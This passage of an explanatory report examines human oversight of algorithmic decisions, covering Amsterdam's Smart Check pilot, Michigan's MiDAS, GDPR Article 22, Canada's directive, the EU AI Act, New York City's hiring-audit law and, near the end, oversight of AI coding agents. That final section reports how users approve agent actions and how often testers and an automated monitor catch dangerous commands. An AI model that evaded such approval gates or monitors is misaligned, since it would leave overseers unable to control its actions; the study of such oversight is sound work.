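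Amsterdam's official could stop the pilot within months because the city had built the model itself, had agreed beforehand what to measure, and still had a working alternative. Michigan had put its whole unemployment system on MiDAS. The agency could still end automatic findings without replacing the software, but it took almost two years to do so. Elected representatives became involved late in both places. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the city had set for the pilot to begin.

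The two systems also differed in what a single case could reveal. A claimant in Michigan who knew of the accusation could often disprove it with her pay records, but she could not see that the same averaging had led to accusations against thousands of others. In Amsterdam, a wrongly flagged woman could show that her application was in order, but not that women were wrongly flagged more often than men. The three employees who handled her file could not have seen this disparity either, because it appeared only when the groups were compared.

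Pooled results also hide differences between cases. In the Amsterdam count, a flag that an employee dismissed in five minutes counts the same as one that led to a home visit. Michigan's reversal rates include people who never knew they had been accused and people who lost their tax refunds. Finding out how badly a mistake hurt someone, or whether she received the notice, requires reading her file and sometimes talking to her.

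Amsterdam also let outsiders check its figures. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for eight demographic categories. The method depends on trusting the city, and its staff could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

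### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, the job went back to caseworkers. The city's own tests before the pilot had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. The corrected model treated the same groups worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, thinks that going back was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why AI has to meet a higher standard than people do, when nobody had tried systematically to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

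The objection is strong against the reason Groot Wassink gave. If bias was enough to end the model, the city needed at least a plan for the same bias in the old process. The objection is weaker against the decision itself, because the model also flagged more people without finding problems at a better rate, so continuing would have meant more needless investigations for no gain. The city could have met both concerns by running the same bias checks on its caseworkers while returning to its 2022 method of testing the model on real applications without affecting the applicants.

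Recent evidence from another Dutch agency shows that such checks on people can find serious problems. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports an internal analysis which found that the UWV, which runs national employment benefits, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. Staff in its enforcement department, including managers, had suspected this from the cases they saw, and the agency's own auditors then examined 1,682 files. Some of the difference could reflect different offences, and the finding concerns fines rather than the choice of whom to investigate. The difference also runs in the opposite direction to the bias Amsterdam measured among its caseworkers, so results from one office don't reliably predict those from another.

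The UWV cannot withdraw its staff as Amsterdam withdrew a model, but it could hide surnames from the people who set fines and then repeat the count. Someone first has to act on the results of the first count. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Racisme en discriminatie bij UWV*, the board had those results from December, and the responsible minister heard about them only after journalists asked.

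## European and Canadian rules: when a person must take part in the decision

Amsterdam planned for staff to check every flag from Smart Check before it affected anyone's benefit. European data-protection law gives public bodies a reason to do this, because it restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Canada's federal rules and the EU's AI Act also give people a part in single decisions, and add duties for the system as a whole. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that lawmakers rely too much on people to oversee single decisions, which they usually cannot do, and that this reliance makes bad tools easier to adopt.

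### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan or benefit would normally qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

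All these duties concern one decision about one person. The main system-level duty is in Article 35, which requires organisations to assess the risks before they systematically evaluate people by automated means and base significant decisions on the results. This duty is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender whose staff make the final decision may fall outside Article 22 and still have to do the assessment.

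The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap. If an agency under the GDPR ran software like Michigan's, the article could cover the fraud findings that the software made alone, but it might not cover those in which staff had some part, although many of Michigan's findings of that kind were wrong too. Data protection authorities have tried to narrow the gap with guidance, which Green quotes, that a person's involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

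### A score can be a decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a leading German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weightings secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

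The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the lender would be unable to give one. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Baum and Laux point out that their causal analysis does not settle whether a score counts as a decision in law. The law may treat the score as the decision even when a loan officer has to sign every refusal and is therefore a necessary step in the process.

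Whether a lender draws strongly on a score can be judged only across many decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, so a low override rate helped to decide whether a rule about single decisions applied. The Court did not say how low the rate must be. A lender whose staff approve 30 of every 100 low scorers is probably at less legal risk than one whose staff approve 1, even if the 30 loans were unwise.

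In February 2025 the Court strengthened the individual's position again, in a case about a customer who could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. It held that the company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

### The pending amendment

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, apparently had doubts too. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council draft that seemed to drop the change.

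A later compromise, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but loosens the contract exception through a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation. Suppose a bank automates decisions on small loans. On a strict reading, automation is not "necessary" for the contract if staff could make the decisions. Under the recital, the bank would no longer have to show that only software could make them. An applicant could still ask for a person to review her case, but only after the refusal and if she knew she could ask.

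That was a working text from April, and the wording may have changed since. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Until the institutions agree, the original Article 22 remains in force.

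### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, binds federal departments. Before launching a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. In the 2021 text that Green surveyed, software could decide alone at the two lowest levels, but at the two highest a person had to make the final decision and the process had to include specific points at which people could intervene.

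At every level, departments had to test their data for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule and tell people how to challenge a decision. Systems from the second level up also needed review by outside experts. A department's top official had to approve systems at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve those at the fourth. The government revised the directive in 2023 and 2025 but kept the four levels.

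Under the questionnaire, departments can replace human involvement in individual decisions with safeguards for the whole system. A system with a raw impact score of 55 per cent falls in the third level, which starts just above 50. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for safeguards, such as consultation and procedures for testing data, its score is reduced by 15 per cent. The system then drops to the second level, where the 2021 text let software decide alone.

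That exchange could make sense if a department has tested a system well, because a person may then add little to each decision. But departments answer the questions themselves, and they earn many of the points for having a procedure, whether or not it has reduced errors.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular situation, and to stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence,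 training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may exempt some police and border uses from this rule.

Baum and Laux therefore argue that Article 14 calls for a different kind of involvement from Article 22, which lawyers widely read as requiring that no decision be made without a person. An employer could satisfy one and break the other. If software rejects job applicants by itself while a trained supervisor watches and can stop it, the arrangement might meet Article 14 and still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR. If a recruiter has to sign every rejection but does not understand how the ranking works, her signature may keep the employer outside Article 22, at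 least until a regulator examines the process closely, but she does not provide the effective oversight that Article 14 requires.

The Act also imposes duties that cover the whole system. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, collect and analyse data on its performance after sale, report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about problems. An employer sees only its own applicants, so a provider that pools reports from many customers can find faults that no single customer would notice.

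Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers split the AI proposals from the rest of the Omnibus to extend the deadlines in time, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). They adopted the AI part on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers both the monitoring and oversight duties, so the GDPR is still the main law for an agency that buys a benefits system in 2026.

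| | Duties for one decision | Duties for the system |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No solely automated significant decisions, with exceptions; human intervention on request | Risk assessment before some kinds of processing |
| Canada's directive (2021 text) | A person makes the final decision at the two highest levels; recourse | Impact assessment, bias testing and monitoring; expert review and senior approval at higher levels |
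| EU AI Act (high-risk duties delayed) | Overseers able to reject an output; two people confirm some biometric matches | Risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reports, withdrawal |

### Forty-one policies and the people they rely on

Green collected 41 documents, of which 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk assessments in US criminal justice or the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces an output, which is case-level oversight. His survey does not test audits or other controls on a whole system.

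Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". The counts do not measure how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the fourteen documents on discretion come from the two groups of US tools, which Green chose because they were controversial.

He argues that none of the approaches offers reliable protection. A ban on solely automated decisions doesn't cover most of the contested tools, since courts and welfare agencies usually have a person make the final decision. It also gives agencies a reason to add someone who approves everything. The right to ask for human review afterwards has the weakness Mashaw saw in hearings, and it can be slow.

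Green argues that discretion fails because people are bad at recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. They miss problems it does not flag and follow its advice despite contrary evidence. London police using live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges do depart from algorithmic advice, but often in harmful ways, as Green shows with evidence that includes the Kentucky research.

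The "meaningful" policies require a reviewer who can disagree, understands the system, and weighs other information. None defines how much of this is enough. In the experiments Green cites, explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones. Seeing a model's workings also made its errors harder to detect. Training reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, which is a problem for Article 14 because it depends partly on overseers staying aware of their tendency to over-rely.

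Some of the guidance can also lead reviewers to reject correct outputs. Regulators warn that if reviewers almost never disagree with a system, its decisions may count as solely automated. Suppose a tool makes 5 mistakes in 100 decisions, and an agency expects its staff to reject 10 outputs to show that they are paying attention. A reviewer who catches all 5 mistakes must also reject 5 correct outputs. If each decision is a yes or no, those 5 rejections are new mistakes, and the agency ends up with as many as the tool made alone.

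Green's evidence is strong enough to shift the burden of proof, but it does not show that the task is impossible. Many of the experiments used laypeople or simulated decisions, and nearly all judged people by accuracy. Green himself mentions Allegheny's screeners as an exception. Later results are mixed, including those on bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County.

His deeper argument comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the ironies of automation. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks them to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. This argument holds when the staff and the algorithm use the same information. Allegheny's screeners had more information than the faulty score used, so they could improve on it without being better forecasters.

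### Does the duty make bad tools acceptable?

Green's second criticism is that promising a human check makes it easier to adopt a tool that nobody should use. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk assessment called COMPAS at sentencing. The court worried about errors, bias and due process, so it required a list of warnings and relied on the judge's discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score cannot change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries remain.

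He also argues that the duty shifts blame down to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers for how they had used it. The police chief also blamed them, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers had investigated badly, but they had not made the decision to buy the system.

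In these examples, officials used human review as a defence, but the examples do not show that they would have given up the tool without it. Green does not compare places with and without a duty of human review. Amsterdam had promised human checks but still ended its pilot because of the results. Human checks need not stop people from examining the system, though they may reduce the pressure to do so.

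Green adds that human review would not solve the whole problem even if reviewers made no mistakes. If a city uses face recognition for surveillance that violates people's rights, correcting every false match makes the surveillance more effective. Whether the city should use it at all is a question about the whole system.

### Written justification and public approval

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing its plan to use an algorithm. Some uses would be banned, including, in his view, face recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision needs individual judgement and how well tests support the algorithm, given the stakes.

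| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must first show that the combination improves decisions and that people can do the checking it assigns them. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople, then laboratory tests with the officials who will use the tool, then monitoring after launch. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before anyone uses the algorithm. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get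 the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting.

The scheme can lead to more automation as well as less. Green thinks too much human involvement could make the results worse where a well-tested algorithm makes a decision that needs little discretion.

Amsterdam nearly met his first stage by testing Smart Check before launch. It fell short of the second because it ran the pilot against the Participation Council's advice and the elected council heard of it late. Michigan would probably have failed the first stage, since a test on a few hundred past claims would have exposed the wage averaging.

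One reply is that lawmakers can improve the overseers. Johann Laux, in a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust", accepts that people may lack the competence or the right incentives to oversee AI. He applies safeguards from democratic government to the overseers, such as limited terms, collective decisions, duties to give reasons and review by courts. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out conditions for effective oversight, including real power to intervene, access to the relevant facts and suitable intentions. Both proposals keep a person close to the decision and make an institution responsible for whether that person can do the job. They therefore overlap with Green's proposal more than they contradict it, though nobody has shown that they work in an agency.

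Others object that Green considers too few of the roles a person can play in a decision. In "Humans in the Loop" (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe several roles besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. An official who is bad at correcting errors may do one of these well. Lawmakers would then have to specify which roles they want the person to fill, since slowing a process down and correcting it require different people and different amounts of time.

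The hardest objection for Green is that he requires evidence that reviewers improve decisions but gives none that written justifications and public votes do. Elected bodies can approve bad rules. New Jersey's legislature wrote gun charges into the release recommendations, and the judiciary's published audit does not test whether that improved them. Selective labels may also prevent an agency from proving an improvement before launch. Still, outsiders can at least check a report that an agency must publish, but not a screener's unrecorded judgement.

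### Individual justice

Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments, and a woman missed hers because she was nursing her dying father. The rule may be accurate in that most people who miss two appointments have found work. The office may even be right that she could have telephoned. She can still argue that the office should consider her reasons before treating her like the rest.

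In "Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops", first published in 2020, Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who works on law and ethics, bases the case for human involvement on individual justice, meaning that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits rather than by generalising from other cases. A model trained on past cases works by generalising, and a more detailed model still treats each person as an example of a group, though a narrower one. Binns argues that only human judgement can provide individual justice. He recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency, because two officials may weigh the same reasons differently.

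Override studies have little bearing on this argument, because no later event would show whether the office should have excused the woman. An audit cannot replace the judgement about her case either, because an auditor compares groups. So the value is a reason to keep a person in some decisions even when the system as a whole works well.

Binns's argument does not justify every human reviewer. An official with 15 seconds per file cannot assess anyone on their merits. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, which suggests that a tool can displace the judgement it leaves to the official. People also generalise, sometimes from prejudice, and the staff who imposed the fines at the Dutch benefits agency UWV had every opportunity to look at the individual. Binns's argument is most persuasive when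 the official has the time to listen and the authority to make an exception, and when the question is what someone deserves or needs. It is weaker for a bail hearing confined to the risk of misconduct.

### A right to a good machine decision

The law professor Aziz Huq reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in "A Right to a Human Decision" (*Virginia Law Review*, 2020). He considers four possible justifications for such a right and finds that none supports a general one: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand for individual treatment, and harms to others. Human officials often decide without hearing from the person or explaining themselves, and they rely on generalisations of their own. He would limit machine decisions according to what prediction can technically do.

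Within those limits, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people it rates at a 20 per cent risk go on to have the outcome. Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly, to cover due process, privacy and discrimination in how the state builds and runs the system.

This would let an individual challenge the system itself. A man accused by software like Michigan's could argue that the agency should not have inferred weekly earnings from quarterly averages, without first having to persuade an official about his own pay records. If he won, the remedy could apply to everyone in his position, whereas a successful request for human intervention under Article 22 normally changes only one result.

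Calibration would not settle every dispute. Someone would still have to choose the cutoff, and a court would have to decide which measure of fairness the right protects, just as Amsterdam had to choose a measure for its model. It also would not help the woman who was nursing her father, because the office's prediction about people like her could be correct.

Huq's right also depends on evidence that a single claimant rarely has. She would know at most her own score, but she would need error rates for thousands of other people to show that the system was badly calibrated.

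## New York City: a law that requires audits of hiring software

To use Huq's right to a good machine decision, a claimant would need figures about thousands of other people. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a few such figures about their hiring software. The city enacted the law in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of this kind of commercial software.

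### What employers must do

The law covers hiring and promotion software that gives applicants a score, ranking or recommendation, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, the law does not cover decisions on pay or dismissal, or tools that look for people who have not yet applied.

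An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes auditors who helped build or use the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors. Auditors normally work from records of the tool's past use, and several employers may pool their records.

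The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer need not offer one.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the software selects 30 women and 40 men for an interview. The ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor makes the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race.

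Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a reason to look for discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that, but selecting two more women would have raised it to 0.8. With groups this small, a tool that treated women and men alike would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more by chance in about one comparison in seven. If the software had selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the same gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

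Some tools only score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, which can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose that among the same 200 applicants, 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The minimum audit would report a ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, who are 13 men and 7 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

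Neither calculation tests whether the software picks people who do the job well. A lottery would usually have ratios close to 1.

### How a recruiter's discretion removes the audit

Under DCWP's rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including one reached by a person.

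| Employer | Weight of software score | Weight of interview | Weight of references | Audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10% | No |

The software has the same weight at B as at A, but B avoids the audit because it officially gives its interviewers more weight than the software. Official weight is also a poor guide to how much a score affects the result. Suppose B's interviewers give nearly everyone 7 or 8 out of 10, while the software's scores run from 1 to 10. An applicant with 9 from the software and 7 from the interview gets 7.1 points before references (0.4 × 9 + 0.5 × 7). An applicant with 4 from the software and 8 from the interview gets 5.6. The first applicant is ahead because of the software's score, yet B can still truthfully claim that it puts more weight on the interview.

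An employer can therefore avoid auditing the whole system by claiming that people oversee individual decisions. The exemption makes some sense, because a score that recruiters rarely follow can do less harm. But a recruiter who reads one application at a time cannot tell whether the software favours men, however much discretion she has. The law also requires no record of how often recruiters depart from the score, which is the kind of evidence that mattered in the SCHUFA case. Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar gap.

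Some employers seem to think the exemption is wider than it is. If software rejects people before anyone reads their applications, it alone decides who reaches the next stage. The rule's example is a tool that screens résumés for interviews, which needs an audit even though the employer does not use it for the final choice. Wright and colleagues found statements telling applicants that a company did not rely solely on such tools, but that is not enough to exempt the company from the law.

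### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents as job seekers would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The employers sampled were mostly companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
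|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used covered software, so these figures do not give a compliance rate. The 18 reports would mean that 90 per cent had published an audit if 20 employers used such software, but only 9 per cent if 200 did. An employer with no report may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not cover its software, or may be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The students also did not apply for the jobs, so they missed notices that employers sent by email.

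The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City to comply. This may not have helped applicants, since no one has to audit the recruiters who took over.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This could mean that the software treats groups fairly evenly or that employers mostly publish good results. In interviews for a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, people who work in auditing said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors sell audits, so they have some interest in describing a large problem. But another employer had taken down a report with low ratios in two categories, and selective publication would explain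 the figures better than an unusually fair sample of employers.

Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would give an applicant's lawyer evidence.

The rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The reports omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The exemption prevents meaningless ratios based on very few people, but it also leaves the smallest groups with the least information.

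### An audit of the enforcer

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received very few, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that DCWP received no complaints in roughly the first six months.

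The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 phone line by posing as complainants. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring software never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

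The main problem, which a better telephone line would not solve, is that most rejected applicants have no way of knowing that they should complain. They rarely know whether software scored them, and they cannot see the weights that determine whether the law applies. Complaints also have the weakness that Mashaw saw in hearings.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody fully investigated. They involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted results. All 32 companies had already published an audit, since they came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled. The difference between the two counts is good evidence that DCWP's checks were weak, but it is not evidence about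 employers that published no audit.

The sources disagree about whether DCWP can investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues state that the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. As the review of the 32 companies shows, anyone can read a company's website, but finding an unpublished audit or learning how recruiters weigh a score would require more than that.

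DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking and more technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The improvements it accepted mostly concern cases that someone has already reported.

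### New staff in 2026

DCWP has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450 and to create a research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The division could do the technical checks that the Comptroller found missing. The agency's largest settlement in this period, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay.

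In October 2026, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that nobody can avoid responsibility for breaking the law by relying on an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). DCWP also proposed a rule to apply this principle to its consumer-protection work. The principle rules out blaming the software, but employers avoid the audit under Local Law 144 by claiming that a person made the decision. In May, council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP to receive complaints, according to Hoodline (2026). None of these measures changes Local Law 144's definition of a covered tool.

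In December 2025, New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Federal agencies had been told earlier that year to give such cases low priority. The state amendment gives employers a stronger reason to fix a biased tool, but also a stronger reason not to publish a ratio that shows the bias.

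### Faults of the law and limits of audits

Two other states have chosen different parts of the same job, as Washington Legal Foundation describes.

| | Audit | Rule about results | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Independent, yearly and public | None in this law | Yes |
| Illinois, from January 2026 | None | AI must not have a discriminatory effect | Yes, with details still undecided |
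| Connecticut, from October 2027 | None, but courts may consider evidence of testing | General discrimination law | Yes |

The narrow scope of New York City's audit requirement is a flaw in that particular law. Any such law must define which systems it covers, but it need not let employers privately decide whether theirs qualify. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Employers could then no longer avoid an audit by overstating their recruiters' influence on hiring decisions.

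Lawmakers also chose not to set a standard for audit results. According to DCWP guidance described in Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance On Law*, employers need not act on what an audit finds. In one of the rule's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. This law would let an employer publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other laws might not. Lawmakers could set a minimum of 0.8, but they would need a rule for small groups. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so one more high scorer among them would raise the ratio to 0.44.

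Deciding what counts as fair is difficult in any audit, as Amsterdam found when it had to choose between measures of fairness. A minimum ratio would also give employers more reason to claim an exemption, so it would work badly unless lawmakers fixed the law's scope too.

The law also doesn't require anyone to stop using a tool after a bad audit. Officials who saw poor results in Michigan and Amsterdam could end the practice themselves, whereas New York City's law relies on applicants and employers to respond to audit results posted on a web page. Wright and colleagues found that none of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to guide an applicant's choice. Even a clear report would not show whether human recruiters were any fairer.

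Weak enforcement is partly a general problem, since any audit requirement needs an agency with money, skills and access to records. In New York City, DCWP made it worse by waiting for complaints about software that applicants cannot see. Wright and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, which would at least show DCWP whose yearly audit was overdue.

Other weaknesses would remain under a better law. The employer or vendor pays the auditor and supplies the data, and the vendor often controls the software's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let an audit omit some periods of past data if the summary discloses this. New Jersey's courts hold the records they audit, so they have access to the data,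 but their audits are still not independent.

An organisation has a reason to avoid paying for an audit that can be used against it. Connecticut's law partly addresses this, because an employer accused of discrimination there will be able to cite its testing in its defence. That gives employers a reason to test, although a court would still have to judge whether the testing was adequate.

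## AI agents: approving single actions and deciding on release

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, chooses and carries out steps towards a goal a person has set. Unlike hiring software that gives a recruiter a score, an agent can act directly, for example by editing files or running commands. Much of the data on how people oversee agents comes from coding agents, which write software. With these agents, case-level oversight means approving, rejecting or interrupting a single action. At the system level, AI companies decide which actions need approval, whether to continue training a model and whether to release it.

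### From approving to watching

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a payment page. The agent reads the code, edits a file and then needs to run a command on her computer to test the change. It shows her the command and waits for her to approve it, reject it, or allow similar commands from then on. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent by default asked for approval before every file change and command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

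In Baum and Laux's terms, that approval is a gate. If she turns off the approval requests and only watches, ready to interrupt, she has a switch instead.

As users gain experience, they shift from approving each action to interrupting the agent when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the experienced users had roughly 750 sessions each.

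Part of the change may not reflect growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by The Greek Courier, points out that some people may have taken time to change a default they never liked. The rise in interruptions is also weak evidence of safer oversight, since people interrupt for many reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65 per cent said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34 per cent said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

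### How carefully people approve

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if one request in a thousand were dangerous. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they do object when the question is larger and easier to judge.

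Measuring carelessness requires knowing which requests were dangerous. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. It gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate model that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The published totals are enough to calculate how the testers' results and the check's results overlapped.

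| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

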